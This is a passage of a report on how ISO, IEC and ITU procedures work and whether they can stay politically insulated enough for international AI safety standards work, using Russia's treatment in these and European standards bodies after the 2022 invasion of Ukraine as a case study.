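# International standards bodies as politically insulated venues for AI safety work

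## How ISO, IEC and ITU work, and what political insulation would mean

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are the three main formal bodies that write international technical standards. All three are based in Geneva. Their members come from most of the world's countries, including some that are at war with each other or compete for the same technologies. Political insulation is the degree to which such a body's work continues unchanged when its members' governments are in conflict. Whether these bodies are insulated has become important for artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States and China both take part in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If the major powers broke off ordinary diplomatic and scientific contact, technical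 work on AI safety might still be possible in a body like this, or it might stop there too.

### Voluntary standards and where their force comes from

A technical standard sets out characteristics for evaluating a product, process or service. Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, gives the example of the shipping container, for which standards cover the overall dimensions, corner fittings, seals and tests of structural strength. Other standards describe how an organisation should run some part of its business. One of these, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems.

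Under the Statutes of ISO, an approved International Standard is a recommendation that each member is free to follow or not. It can gain force when a buyer writes it into a contract, a regulator refers to it in a rule, or a national standards body republishes it as a national standard.

Trade law also gives ISO and IEC a commercial reason to keep politics out. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) explains that the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade calls on countries to base their regulations on international standards, so that national rules do not become needless obstacles to trade. Many states and companies concentrate on ISO, IEC and the ITU because their standards are generally regarded as meeting this description. The WTO committee that oversees the agreement has named six principles for developing an international standard: transparency,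 openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension". ISO and IEC present their common rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), as a way to safeguard these principles. A committee that excluded a country over a dispute between governments would weaken its own claim to openness, and with it the standing of its standards in trade.

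The same link leads governments to get involved. Western governments used to leave standards mostly to their private sectors, but Barrett describes a marked shift, with the US (in its 2023 strategy), the EU (in its 2022 strategy) and Australia all seeking standards that reflect national values and interests. Standards bodies have always had to balance technical quality against commercial and national motives, so they can only be partly insulated from politics.

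### An association of standards bodies and a union of states

ISO is a non-governmental, not-for-profit association under the Swiss Civil Code. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and since October 2012 it has admitted new members only from countries that the United Nations recognises. Its General Assembly has 133 participating and 29 observing members, and each full member has one vote. The IEC has a similar structure, with a national committee for each country.

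The association is non-governmental, but its members need not be. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private organisation, while the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is part of a state regulator that answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. Both hold the same kind of seat. In joint ISO and IEC committees, each country has one delegation and one vote, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and the IEC.

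A Council governs ISO between yearly assemblies. The Statutes give the Council 21 voting members. Noda's (2026) report on its 130th meeting, *第130回 ISO理事会 報告*, lists six permanent seats, for the national bodies of France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and China. A Technical Management Board of 15 national bodies oversees the committees. Much of the power to punish or protect a member therefore lies with a small group that always includes the US and Chinese standards bodies.

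The ITU is an intergovernmental organisation based on a treaty, its Constitution and Convention, which descend from the International Telegraph Convention of 1865. The Constitution of the ITU opens membership to any UN member that accedes. Each member state has one vote in the study groups that draft technical recommendations and at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the supreme body, which meets every four years. Companies and universities can pay to join and take part in the work, but only governments vote, according to Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*. ITU delegates speak for states, whereas participants in ISO and the IEC are not supposed to do so, at least in working groups.

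The two kinds of organisation also raise money differently. ISO's money comes from members' dues, sales of publications, services and donations, while national bodies and experts' employers pay much of the cost of travel and working time. ITU member states choose how much to contribute, in units of CHF 318,000 a year. ITU's *How we are funded* gives a range from one sixteenth of a unit to 40 units, or roughly CHF 20,000 to CHF 12.7 million. In its budget for 2026 and 2027, the ITU Council expects just under 356 units from states, or about CHF 113 million a year, and annual spending of CHF 160 million to CHF 167 million. A large contributor can put real pressure on the ITU by choosing to pay for fewer units, without leaving the organisation.

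### One project from proposal to publication

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC committees have worked under a single rulebook, which replaced the 2024 edition and three separate supplements. ISO (2026) announced the change to its members in a letter of 1 May. The figures below come from the current rulebook, and some of its time limits are new. Committees handled the disputes of 2022 to mid-2026 under earlier editions.

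Each national body chooses its own status in each committee. A P-member (for "participating") takes part in the work and must vote. An O-member (for "observing") receives documents and may comment and attend meetings. A national body that is neither can still vote on the last two drafts of any standard.

| Stage | Who takes part | Time | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of P-members voting say yes, and enough of them name experts |
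| Preparatory | Experts in a working group | No separate limit | Consensus on a working draft |
| Committee | P-members and O-members comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Chair finds consensus among P-members |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | Same two tests as at enquiry |
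| Publication | Central offices in Geneva | 6 weeks | None |

Suppose that a national body wants a standard for reporting AI incidents and brings the idea to a committee with 40 P-members. It names a project leader and attaches a draft, or at least an outline. If 30 P-members vote yes or no and ten abstain, the proposal needs 20 votes in favour, and eleven opponents can stop it. At least five of the countries that voted yes must also name experts to do the work. (In a committee with 16 or fewer P-members, four are enough.)

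The experts then write a working draft. They act in a personal capacity, though the Directives recommend that they keep in close contact with the national body that appointed them. Once they agree, the text goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. National bodies send in comments, and the committee has to answer every one. The chair may skip the committee draft stage unless doing so could compromise consensus or the document's quality.

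The chair judges whether the committee has reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, together with a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. It need not mean unanimity. Opposition counts as sustained only if the objectors stated it at a minuted meeting, maintained it, and form an important part of those concerned. The committee's leaders decide that last point case by case. They must then try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they do not have to succeed, and the objectors can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it.

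At the enquiry stage the draft goes to every national body, whether or not it sits on the committee, and it can fail the second test in the table even if P-members support it. Suppose P-members vote 24 to 9 in favour, which is above two-thirds, and 15 other national bodies vote 10 to 5. The draft fails because 14 of the 48 votes, or 29 per cent, are against it. The committee can then revise it and try again, turn it into a less formal document, or drop it. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it does need technical changes, there is one more vote, on a final text that nobody may alter in substance. A project that has not reached this approval stage within 36 months lapses automatically, with one possible extension of up to a year.

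No single country has a veto at any stage, but a bloc can have one if it makes up more than a third of the P-members voting or, on the later drafts, more than a quarter of all members voting. On the enquiry and final drafts, a vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments, and if the comments are not clearly technical, the dispute can go to the management board. A national body's vote is discarded if its only reason is dislike of the country behind the project. At the proposal stage, an opponent has to give a justification, but the secretariat may not judge whether it is valid. A politically motivated objection is therefore easiest to make before work begins. Later, it has to be made as a technical argument, which is sometimes easy to find.

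### Where politics can get in

These committees could be useful to researchers who work on frontier AI safety, meaning the prevention of severe harm from the most capable models, because rival countries already send experts to them and they can agree on a text that no parliament has to ratify. A safety standard could define terms such as "incident" and "loss of control" so that they mean the same thing in Beijing and San Francisco. It could also set a method for testing whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, specify the checks to run before a release, or list what a developer should record and whom it should alert after an accident. Like any other standard, it would be voluntary until a law or contract required it, so it could not by itself stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

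For AI safety work in these bodies to survive a political rupture, five things would have to survive: membership, attendance, leadership posts, the content of the work, and adoption of the result. These can change independently, so a country might keep its vote in Geneva even though its experts stop attending meetings.

ISO's Council can exclude a country's member body "for cause", and it can suspend certain rights if the organisation's best interest requires it. Both grounds are broad, and neither provision of the Statutes mentions war or sanctions. A member that wants to leave must give notice at least six months before the end of the calendar year. In the ITU, the members are states with rights under a treaty, so any move against one is made by other governments.

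Attendance means turning up, in person or online, and doing some work. Governments can interfere with attendance without changing anyone's membership, by refusing visas or by making companies afraid that a technical discussion will break a sanctions rule. Members can also boycott the work, but the Directives penalise this. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an O-member and must wait 12 months before becoming a P-member again. The same can happen to a P-member that misses two committee meetings in a row and has no experts involved in the work. An abstention counts as taking part, so a reluctant government can easily keep its seat.

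Leadership posts have more influence than their neutral job descriptions suggest. Chairs have no vote, and both the chair and the secretariat, the national body that administers a committee, must set aside any national position. But the chair decides whether there is consensus, and the secretariat nominates the chair. For a subcommittee, the parent committee must approve the nominee by two-thirds of the P-members voting, and the chair can serve up to six years at first and nine in total. The parent committee can also reassign the subcommittee's secretariat by simple majority, but only if the current holder persistently fails in its duties. The 2026 rules encourage secretariats to consider chairs from other countries, which could spread the posts more widely or just give rivals something else to compete over.

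The content of the work is harder to observe. Politics may show in a failed proposal, a vote that splits along alliance lines, or a clause dropped between drafts. Teleanu found that access to many of the documents under discussion in standards bodies is restricted, and Barrett recommends that the organisations publish more on votes and proposals. A committee can also keep all its members participating by avoiding the subjects they disagree about. This should not count as insulation, and for AI safety those subjects may be the ones that matter most.

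In the last stage, governments and companies decide whether to adopt the standard. Adoption is voluntary, so a government can let its experts help draft a standard and then ignore it. A country that has lost its seat can still apply the published text. Even friendly governments do not adopt standards automatically. Barrett points to the difficulty of fitting ISO/IEC 42001 into the European Union while the EU is implementing its own AI Act. China's 2021 strategy aimed to bring 85 per cent of its domestic standards into line with international ones, but Barrett adds that it remains unclear whether this means adopting international standards or exporting Chinese ones.

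## Russia in ISO and IEC after February 2022, and its exclusion from the European bodies

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, both countries had national bodies in ISO and the IEC, as did the countries that went on to arm Ukraine and sanction Russia. Within a month ISO and the IEC had paused work that Russia led, but Russia remained a member and its experts could still attend meetings. The European standards bodies suspended cooperation with Russia one week into the war. Many national organisations belong to both the European and the international bodies, so how strongly they objected to the invasion cannot explain the difference.

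### Russia's place in ISO before the war

Two days before the invasion, the Russian Standardization Institute (FSBI RST), a state institution that runs some international committees for Russia, published *International organization for standardization celebrates 75 years* (2022). According to the article, ISO had 763 technical bodies, and Russia was a P-member of 588 (77 per cent) and an O-member of another 112, so it took part in or observed all but 63.

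Russia was responsible for only 11 ISO bodies, about 1.4 per cent of the total. The institute held two secretariats, for a subcommittee on test methods for cranes and for the committee on the safety of amusement rides. Russia had also initiated few standards. Anton Shalaev, the head of GOST R, said in September 2022 that ISO and the IEC had adopted four standards on Russia's initiative in 2021, which Russia had not managed before in the post-Soviet period (Russian Standardization Institute, 2022).

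These figures understate Russia's standing in ISO's governance. The Soviet Union was a founding member, and Soviet and Russian representatives had held its presidency three times. Russia joined ISO's governing board in 2005 and won election to the Technical Management Board in 2019.

Russia led about one in seventy committees and took part in more than nine in ten, with a vote in most of those. Keeping its experts out would therefore affect far more committees than pausing the ones it led.

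### The letters of March 2022

ISO's Technical Management Board met online from 1 to 3 March 2022, in the first week of the war. *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2022* (2022) lists 16 resolutions from that meeting, none of which concerned the war. The board refused to let a standard on plain language address its readers as "you", and it provisionally approved a subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces.

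On 8 March, ISO's Secretary-General told members in a letter that ISO had postponed all technical meetings under Russian leadership until further notice, "in agreement with our member in Russia" (Mujica, 2022, *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*). Mujica also wrote that ISO was in touch with its Ukrainian member to support that member's work as necessary, and that it remained committed to hearing all voices in its technical community.

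The IEC sent its letter the same evening. Metzger (2022), in *Crisis in Ukraine*, told members that the Russian National Committee had agreed to suspend the activities of the technical committees in which it had a leadership role. This was broader than ISO's postponement of meetings, at least on paper, because suspending activities would normally also stop a committee from circulating drafts and holding ballots, which it can do without meeting. Metzger expected the IEC's work to continue "to the utmost extent" and promised to look for ways to limit the effect on the committees concerned. The IEC's President's Committee, a small group of its senior officers, also recommended a special meeting of the IEC Board.

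Neither ISO nor the IEC used its formal powers against Russia. Suspending a member's rights or reassigning its secretariats would have required some members to vote for or against Russia. Because the Russian members agreed, the two organisations could stop the most awkward meetings without such a vote. Neither Mujica nor Metzger explained how freely the Russian members had agreed, or what would have happened if they had refused. The arrangement had no end date and no conditions for ending it.

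Neither Mujica nor Metzger assigned blame in their letters. Mujica referred to "the current situation in Russia and Ukraine" and Metzger to a crisis. Some national members were blunter. Ten days later, Germany's standards body, DIN (2022), condemned the invasion as a violation of international law but continued to take part in ISO.

In a second letter, on 22 March, Mujica (2022) wrote of "the ongoing war in Ukraine" and the suffering it caused. ISO's President's Committee had discussed the war the week before. Mujica committed ISO to remaining "an open and neutral platform for technical experts", a phrase very close to one in Metzger's letter, and described collaboration across borders as a driver for peace. Most of the letter dealt with whether American and European experts could legally attend meetings with Russians.

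### The legal basis for staying in the room

Sanctions had made companies nervous about committee work long before 2022. From 2011, participants in some standards committees, particularly in oil and gas, worried that working with members from embargoed countries might break US law. ANSI asked the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) about this in March 2012, on behalf of American oil and gas companies. OFAC replied on 15 August that US companies could take part in international standards work that included Iranian entities, either because the work fell within an exemption for "informational materials" or because a general licence allowed people to collaborate on written publications. ANSI's *OFAC Issues Further Confirmation of Its 2012 Guidance on US Participation* (2016) records that OFAC gave ANSI guidance on its Sudan sanctions in 2016 and confirmed its position on Iran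 that July.

This reasoning treats a standard as a kind of publication and a committee as a group of co-authors. It is convenient for standards bodies, but the Charity & Security Network, which follows the effects of sanctions on non-profit organisations, quoted a specialist blog's view that the 2012 guidance rested on "an unusual interpretation" of OFAC's own rules. An exemption for informational materials fits a finished standard better than a draft that Americans and Iranians are still writing together, which may be why OFAC also pointed to the licence for joint work on publications.

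ISO took independent legal advice on whether taking part in its standards work complied with US and EU sanctions, and CEN, one of the European standards bodies, put the same question to the European Commission. In a summary of the first five years of these inquiries, ISO concluded that taking part did comply. It still advised individuals and their employers to decide for themselves, making their own assessment if they had concerns.

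ANSI (2022) issued a statement on the new Russia sanctions on 8 March, the same day as the ISO and IEC letters. The statement drew on guidance that OFAC had given before the war about other countries. Its intended readers included the organisations that run the US mirror committees and those that hold secretariats for the United States. According to Mujica's summary of the advice, Americans could continue to work with Russian participants as long as the process remained open and nobody shared proprietary or controlled information.

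These two conditions allow ordinary committee work but exclude some of the activity around it. An American engineer could comment on a draft that every national body had received, but could not safely give a Russian colleague an unpublished company design to explain the comment, or arrange a private project with a Russian firm alongside the meeting. (Controlled information falls mainly under export law, which is separate from the sanctions and has caused its own problems over Chinese companies.) In AI safety work, the limit would probably fall between methods and results. A committee could discuss how to test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but a developer might be unable to share the results for its own model.

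European experts had less to rely on. DIN received many questions about whether EU sanctions affected attendance at meetings with Russians, but told its experts it could not give a legal assessment. It had asked the Commission, together with Germany's economics ministry and the DKE, the country's electrotechnical standards organisation. The first feedback was that ISO meetings could count as "multilateral or regional meetings", so EU experts could attend even when representatives of Russia and Belarus were present. Mujica reported the same view on 22 March but called it informal, because the Commission had not yet sent a final statement.

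The word "multilateral" distinguishes cooperation with Russia from membership of a body to which Russia also belongs. That distinction is reasonable and fits the Commission's earlier advice on other sanctions, but it was a weak basis for the work of several hundred committees. Officials could withdraw an informal view as easily as they had given it, and a cautious company could not have relied on it in court. The US position was firmer because it rested on a decade of written guidance, although that guidance was also an agency's reading of its own rules. ISO could not settle the matter, and Mujica wrote that each country or region would have to assess what the sanctions meant for it.

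ISO gave Russia the right to attend, but much of the value of attending depended on the US and the EU allowing Western experts to take part in the same committees. If either had refused, Russia would have kept its seat in committees that many of those experts could no longer join.

### Suspension in Europe

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, do for Europe roughly what ISO and the IEC do for the world. On 2 March 2022 their joint Presidential Committee began a vote by correspondence on their relations with Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and a regional body of post-Soviet states. The vote closed the next day and was unanimous, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Cooperation with DSTU, BELST, Rosstandart, EASC* (2022).

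The committee suspended its cooperation agreement with GOST R immediately and until further notice. It did the same to its agreements with BELST, the Belarusian body, which had been a "companion standardization body" of both organisations, a status for national bodies outside the membership whose experts may take part in some of the work. Ukraine's DSTU had the same status, and in the same vote the committee reaffirmed its support for DSTU and asked European technical committees to give Ukrainian experts their full help. Suspending the BELST agreements cost little, since they were worth €22,360 each to the 2022 budgets.

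Cinzia Missiroli, director for standardization at CEN and CENELEC, then told committee officers how to apply the decisions. The two organisations were removing all access for experts appointed by the suspended organisations, including access to document and project systems. Officers were to make sure that anyone from GOST R or BELST who had been taking part informally no longer had access to the committee or its papers. Missiroli linked the decisions to measures that the European Council had approved on 28 February and 2 March.

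Dealing with the regional body, the Euro-Asian Interstate Council (EASC), was more complicated because Ukraine was one of its 12 members. The Presidential Committee had voted only to pause two pilot projects with the EASC, on lifts and lighting, but Missiroli's notice described all cooperation with it as on hold. Read literally, the notice could have shut out experts from countries that nobody meant to punish, including Ukraine. Missiroli later clarified that the separate agreements with Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Ukraine remained valid and that their experts could still take part.

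The vote was quick and unanimous in large part because Russia had a weak position in CEN and CENELEC. GOST R was never a member of either body. It was an outside partner under an agreement, which they could suspend without taking away anyone's vote or interpreting an exclusion clause. In ISO, GOST R was a full member with rights under the Statutes. The European bodies also draw their members mainly from the EU and countries close to it, most of which had already joined the sanctions, while ISO's members include China, Iran and many other countries that had not. CEN and CENELEC write standards for a European market, so they could drop a Russian partner without damaging their purpose, whereas ISO's standing in trade law depends partly on being open to every country.

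The vote shows how quickly a standards body can end technical cooperation under political pressure when its rules allow it. Nobody had to find fault with the Russian experts' work on lifts or lighting. Because the vote did not concern a member of CEN or CENELEC, it does not show that they would expel one in similar circumstances.

### The same experts under opposite rules

In its notice of 18 March, DIN reported the suspension of GOST R under the heading of CEN and CENELEC. Under the heading of ISO, it reported that meetings had been postponed and explained why German experts could still meet with Russians.

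Whether an expert had to exclude Russian colleagues depended only on which organisation ran the committee. CEN and ISO, for example, each have a technical committee on light and lighting. A German lighting engineer who belonged to both would have had to keep Russian colleagues away from the CEN committee's papers. In the ISO committee, the same engineer could have discussed similar questions with the same Russians and read their comments on the drafts, if GOST R had chosen to take part.

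The legal reasoning was consistent, because the European committees worked with Russians under a bilateral agreement, while the Commission's officials regarded ISO as multilateral. The European suspension kept Russians out of European drafts, but it could not keep technical knowledge from reaching them if European experts were free to raise the same points in ISO. It probably worked better as a statement of support for Ukraine than as a way of denying Russia expertise.

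The German standards body DIN stopped selling and licensing standards to Russia until further notice, citing EU sanctions. Russian companies could no longer buy standards from DIN, although Russian experts might still be helping to write some of them through ISO.

### Exclusion by an industry group

The International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG), whose members are aerospace companies, went further than CEN and CENELEC. Its Executive Committee voted unanimously to suspend its Russian member companies. According to IAQG's announcement, the decision barred them from its committees, writing teams, meetings, votes and computer systems. It also applied in the group's regional organisations for Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific.

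The IAQG also stopped recognising quality certificates that Russian entities held under its 9100, 9110 and 9120 standards, and it withdrew access to its database of certified suppliers. These measures affected companies' ability to use the standards in business. A Russian manufacturer might comply fully with a standard and still be unable to show its customers a certificate that the industry accepted.

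Companies have stronger reasons than national standards bodies to exclude Russian participants. They are directly exposed to sanctions, and in aerospace much of what they discuss is commercially or militarily sensitive, so ANSI's conditions on proprietary and controlled information would be harder to meet. The IAQG said its measures would stay in place until key countries lifted or resolved their sanctions. The length of the exclusion therefore depends on foreign policy, which is nearly the opposite of political insulation.

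Frontier AI is more like aerospace than lighting, because a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and governments increasingly treat it as strategic. A safety group of AI developers could have more expertise than an ISO committee, but if political relations broke down, its members would have many of the same reasons to leave that IAQG members had for expelling other members.

### The dissent from neutrality

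Standards Australia, an ISO member, was not content with neutrality. It told its stakeholders that the invasion was unprovoked, unjust and illegal, and it made its views known to ISO and the IEC. Its head of international work, Karen Batt, wanted both organisations to take a stronger position, condemning the violence and supporting global efforts to make Russia stop, according to the Australian trade magazine Pump Industry.

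However, it did not leave or tell its experts to boycott the work. Until ISO and the IEC made other arrangements, it would support Australians who continued to contribute. It would equally respect anyone who chose to stay away from committee activities involving Russian institutions.

This moved the decision from the organisation to individual experts. An expert could refuse to work with Russians without Australia losing its place on the committee, since a P-member can keep voting even if some of its people are absent. But every refusal would also deprive the committee of expertise. If enough experts from enough countries had refused, Russian participation would have remained lawful and official while the committees became less useful. Nothing in ISO's letters would have prevented that, and a count of members or votes would not have shown it.

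Standards Australia's position also suggests one reason ISO stayed neutral. A national body that left would have lost influence over hundreds of standards to the remaining members, including Russia, so even a member that thought ISO's response inadequate had more to lose by leaving than by complaining.

### Three Russian bids for new secretariats

GOST R, Russia's member body, appears in three of the 89 resolutions that ISO's Technical Management Board adopted between January and 26 September 2022. In each case, GOST R had offered to take over a secretariat. The board thanked it for the offer, but the secretariat went to someone else.

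| Date in 2022 | Committee | Countries whose bodies made offers | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 June | Analysis of gases (TC 158) | Russia, China | China |
| 21 June | Supporting technologies (TC 176/SC 3, quality management) | Russia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Australia, China | Australia |
| 25 July | Personal safety equipment (TC 188/SC 1) | Russia, France, China | France |

In March, GOST R agreed to postpone the meetings of the committees it led, but by the summer it was asking to lead three more. The board listed it with the other candidates and did not suggest that it was ineligible. Russia could therefore still compete for leadership posts, at least formally, four and five months into the war.

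Russia's three defeats could reflect an unofficial penalty or ordinary bad luck. The members may well have been reluctant to give Russia a new post, but the resolutions contain no votes or reasons. China lost two of the same three contests and won the one in which Russia was its only rival. If the board had drawn the winners by lot, the chance of Russia losing all three would have been one half times four fifths times two thirds, or about 27 per cent.

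In the second contest, Standards Australia, which had asked ISO to take a stronger line against Russia, won the secretariat over GOST R. The board then encouraged Standards Australia to discuss a partnership with Rwanda's standards body and with Kazakhstan's, which had also lost the contest.

The board also appointed or reappointed 33 committee chairs between the start of March and late September. Iran's national body nominated two of them and GOST R nominated none. This is weak evidence, because chairs serve for several years and the board does not approve subcommittee chairs. Only a Russian-held chair that fell vacant and then went to someone else would show a change.

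### Which Russian secretariats moved, and when meetings resumed

The board reassigned five secretariats in that period, including the three in the table. The other two, for boilers and pressure vessels and for power transmission chains, both went to China. No resolution names GOST R as losing a secretariat, but for all five reassignments ISO named only the new holder, so the resolutions alone do not rule out that one of the previous holders was Russian. The five did not include either of the secretariats that the Russian Standardization Institute had listed in February, which covered crane test methods and amusement rides.

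It is also unclear when Russian-led meetings resumed. ISO had postponed them by letter, and no board resolution up to late September confirms or lifts the postponement. ISO handled this interruption informally, although it was more sensitive than the one caused by the pandemic. For COVID-19, the board had adopted exceptional measures on ballot periods and meeting notices, extended them by resolution and then ended them on a fixed date.

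Because the pause was informal, GOST R avoided a public sanction, and ISO avoided setting a precedent that members might later have tried to use against each other. The informality also made the pause hard for outsiders to check, since a committee's secretariat might have resumed meetings after a few months, or held them online, without any governing body recording the change.

A long pause could also have done damage without anyone voting on Russia. In June 2022 the board decided to introduce a stricter rule on late projects, which it had delayed because of the pandemic. Previously, a committee that missed a deadline had six months to decide what to do. Under the new rule, due to take effect in May 2023, ISO would automatically cancel a project if the committee had not acted by the deadline. The resolution made no exception for committees whose meetings ISO had postponed. A Russian-led committee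 could still have asked for more time by correspondence, but one that had stopped working altogether would have begun to lose its projects.

### Russia's account in September 2022

ISO's General Assembly met in Abu Dhabi in the week of 19 September 2022, its first in-person meeting in three years. Russia sent a delegation led by Shalaev, with staff from GOST R's central office and the Russian Standardization Institute, including the head of the institute's department for cooperation with ISO.

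Shalaev said that international standardization was acting independently of politics. By his account, Russia was still a full member of ISO and the IEC and had complete access to all standards. Its experts could connect to both organisations' databases online and help to develop standards, and its rights to chairs and secretariats in the relevant committees were "preserved". He also said that the number of drafts being developed on Russia's initiative was growing.

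Shalaev had an obvious interest in showing that Western governments had failed to isolate Russia, but other evidence supports the central part of the claim. The delegation was in Abu Dhabi, and the Technical Management Board had treated GOST R as an eligible candidate that summer. Shalaev's statement about preserved rights does not establish that meetings had resumed, because a national body can keep its right to chair a committee while that committee's meetings are on hold. The claim of "complete access to all standards" is hard to reconcile with DIN's decision to stop selling to Russia, unless Shalaev meant the ISO and IEC documents that Russia received as a member.

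It is unclear whether the IEC Board held its special meeting or, if it did, what it decided. If Shalaev's account was accurate, the Board had not expelled the Russian committee or permanently removed its leadership rights by September. It might still have extended the suspension, found temporary replacements for Russian officers or decided to do nothing.

ISO's Council, which can suspend or exclude members, met on 21 September, in the same week as the General Assembly. None of the 13 resolutions in ISO's *List of Resolutions Adopted During the 119th Council Meeting* (2022) mentions Russia, Ukraine or the war. The Council upgraded the membership of St Kitts and Nevis, chose a treasurer, and ended both the state of force majeure it had recognised because of COVID-19 and its fast-track procedure for urgent decisions.

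This absence is fairly good evidence that the Council took no open action against Russia at that meeting. The members may still have discussed the subject, since resolutions record decisions but not debate. One of the 13 resolutions also ratified a package of earlier fast-track decisions without listing them. But the meeting was a natural occasion to affirm or limit Russia's rights, and the Council did neither in public.

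### From 2023 to 2026

GOST R does not appear in the first 23 resolutions in ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2023* (2023), which run from January to the board's meeting in Miami on 2 and 3 March. A year into the war, the board's public business was much the same as before the invasion, and included appointing chairs, allocating new committees and revising the Directives.

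Russia's exact position in 2026 is harder to establish than its position in 2022. There is strong evidence that it kept its ISO membership through the first seven months of the war. There is much weaker evidence on whether it still leads the 11 bodies it led in February 2022, whether it has gained or lost others, and how many Western experts will now work in a committee with a Russian chair. Russia can lose a leadership post without a political decision, for instance when a chair's term ends and the parent committee does not approve the next Russian nominee. ISO membership alone also does not show where Russian experts are still active, because a national body chooses its status separately in each committee, including SC 42.

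## Russia in the ITU from the 2022 Council to the 2026 elections in Doha

ISO and the IEC avoided a vote on Russia in March 2022 because Russia's national bodies agreed to a pause. The ITU's member states reached no such agreement, and on 9 March, 13 days after the invasion of Ukraine began, they voted to keep Russians out of the posts that lead the ITU's standards work. By November 2026 Russia had lost most of the ITU elections it had entered, but it was still a member state with a delegation, a vote and the right to submit proposals.

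### The standardization assembly of March 2022

The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly normally meets every four years to set the programme for the ITU's standards work and appoint the leaders of its study groups. The pandemic delayed the 2020 assembly until 1–9 March 2022, when about 1,680 people from 146 countries took part, some 900 of them in person in Geneva. Nominations had closed on 14 February, ten days before Russia invaded Ukraine, so Russia's candidates were already on the list.

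A report by Japan's communications ministry, *国際電気通信連合(ITU)世界電気通信標準化総会(WTSA-20)の結果概要報告* (2022), describes how the dispute began. On the first day of the assembly, Ukraine, the 27 EU countries, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Ghana condemned Russia's invasion in a joint statement. Ukraine then opposed every Russian nominee, arguing that Russia had violated the UN Charter. Russia replied that nationality was not among the criteria for the posts, and Belarus supported it.

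Russia's argument had some merit, since Ukraine was objecting to the Russian government's actions and not to the nominees' qualifications. But the lack of a nationality clause only made Russians eligible, and they still needed the assembly to appoint them.

The objection immediately held up the appointment of Russia's Alexey Borodin as a vice-chair of the assembly itself, one of six representing the ITU's regional organisations. ITU's *Chairmen/Vice-Chairmen of the Assembly* (2022) put his name in square brackets, which meant that members had to consult further. According to *ISOC at WTSA-20* (Oluoch, 2022), an update for Internet Society members, the assembly elected the other five and postponed a decision on Borodin. He never got the post.

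The study groups mattered more, because their leaders serve for years. On 8 March, ITU's *Results of the consultations concerning the appointment of chairmen and vice-chairmen* (2022) put seven Russian nominees in brackets.

| Group | Post Russia sought | Had the nominee served a term? | Other nominees from Russia's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group on working methods and priorities | Vice-chair | No | Uzbekistan |
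| Study Group 2, service operation and numbering | Vice-chair | No | None |
| Study Group 3, tariffs and economic policy | Vice-chair | Yes | None |
| Study Group 11, signalling and protocols | Chair | Yes | None |
| Study Group 17, security | Vice-chair | Yes | None |
| Study Group 20, internet of things and smart cities | Vice-chair | Yes | None |
| Vocabulary committee | Vice-chair for Russian | Yes | None |

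In six of these seven groups, removing the Russian officer left the whole region without one, including countries that had nothing to do with the invasion. The chair of Study Group 11, which a Russian had held for one term, went to India.

Heads of delegation met several times without settling the matter, and on the last day the ITU's staff gave the assembly a list with the Russian names still unresolved. Ukraine, the EU countries and six others spoke for deleting them, while Russia, Belarus and China spoke against. When the chair announced that the assembly agreed to the deletion, Russia raised a point of order and asked for a secret ballot. States then voted 53 to 19 for deletion, with 28 abstentions.

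Only 34 states had spoken for deletion on the last day, so at least 19 others voted for it without having done so. Only three states had spoken on Russia's side, but it had more support than that in the vote. Although the war was less than two weeks old, 47 of the 100 states that voted did not endorse the exclusion.

The assembly did not restrict Russia's participation in the technical work. Russian delegates attended with delegates from six other countries in the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of post-Soviet states. Borodin, whom the assembly had denied two posts, chaired the RCC's coordination meetings throughout the session. The RCC reported that the assembly had approved its 29 common proposals and reflected them in the final documents.

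The Japanese communications ministry summarized the results of the ITU's World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly in its slides, 総務省's *国際電気通信連合(ITU)世界電気通信標準化総会(WTSA-20)の結果概要*. They list one proposal from Russia's region, on using hexadecimal digits in phone and SIM-card numbers, that the assembly passed to a study group instead of adopting. The assembly did the same with an Arab proposal on open mobile networks and a European one on submarine cables. Delegates also removed language on privacy and cybercrime that several regions wanted in a cybersecurity resolution, after Japan, the United States and European countries argued that these subjects lay outside the ITU's mandate. These are old disagreements about what the ITU is for, and the war in Ukraine does not seem to have changed how delegates handled them.

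### The Council debate and Resolution 1408

The ITU Council has 48 member states and oversees the organisation between Plenipotentiary Conferences. In March 2022 Russia had a seat and Ukraine did not. Shortly before the Council met in Geneva on 21 March, a group of mostly Western states submitted a draft resolution on helping Ukraine rebuild its telecommunications.

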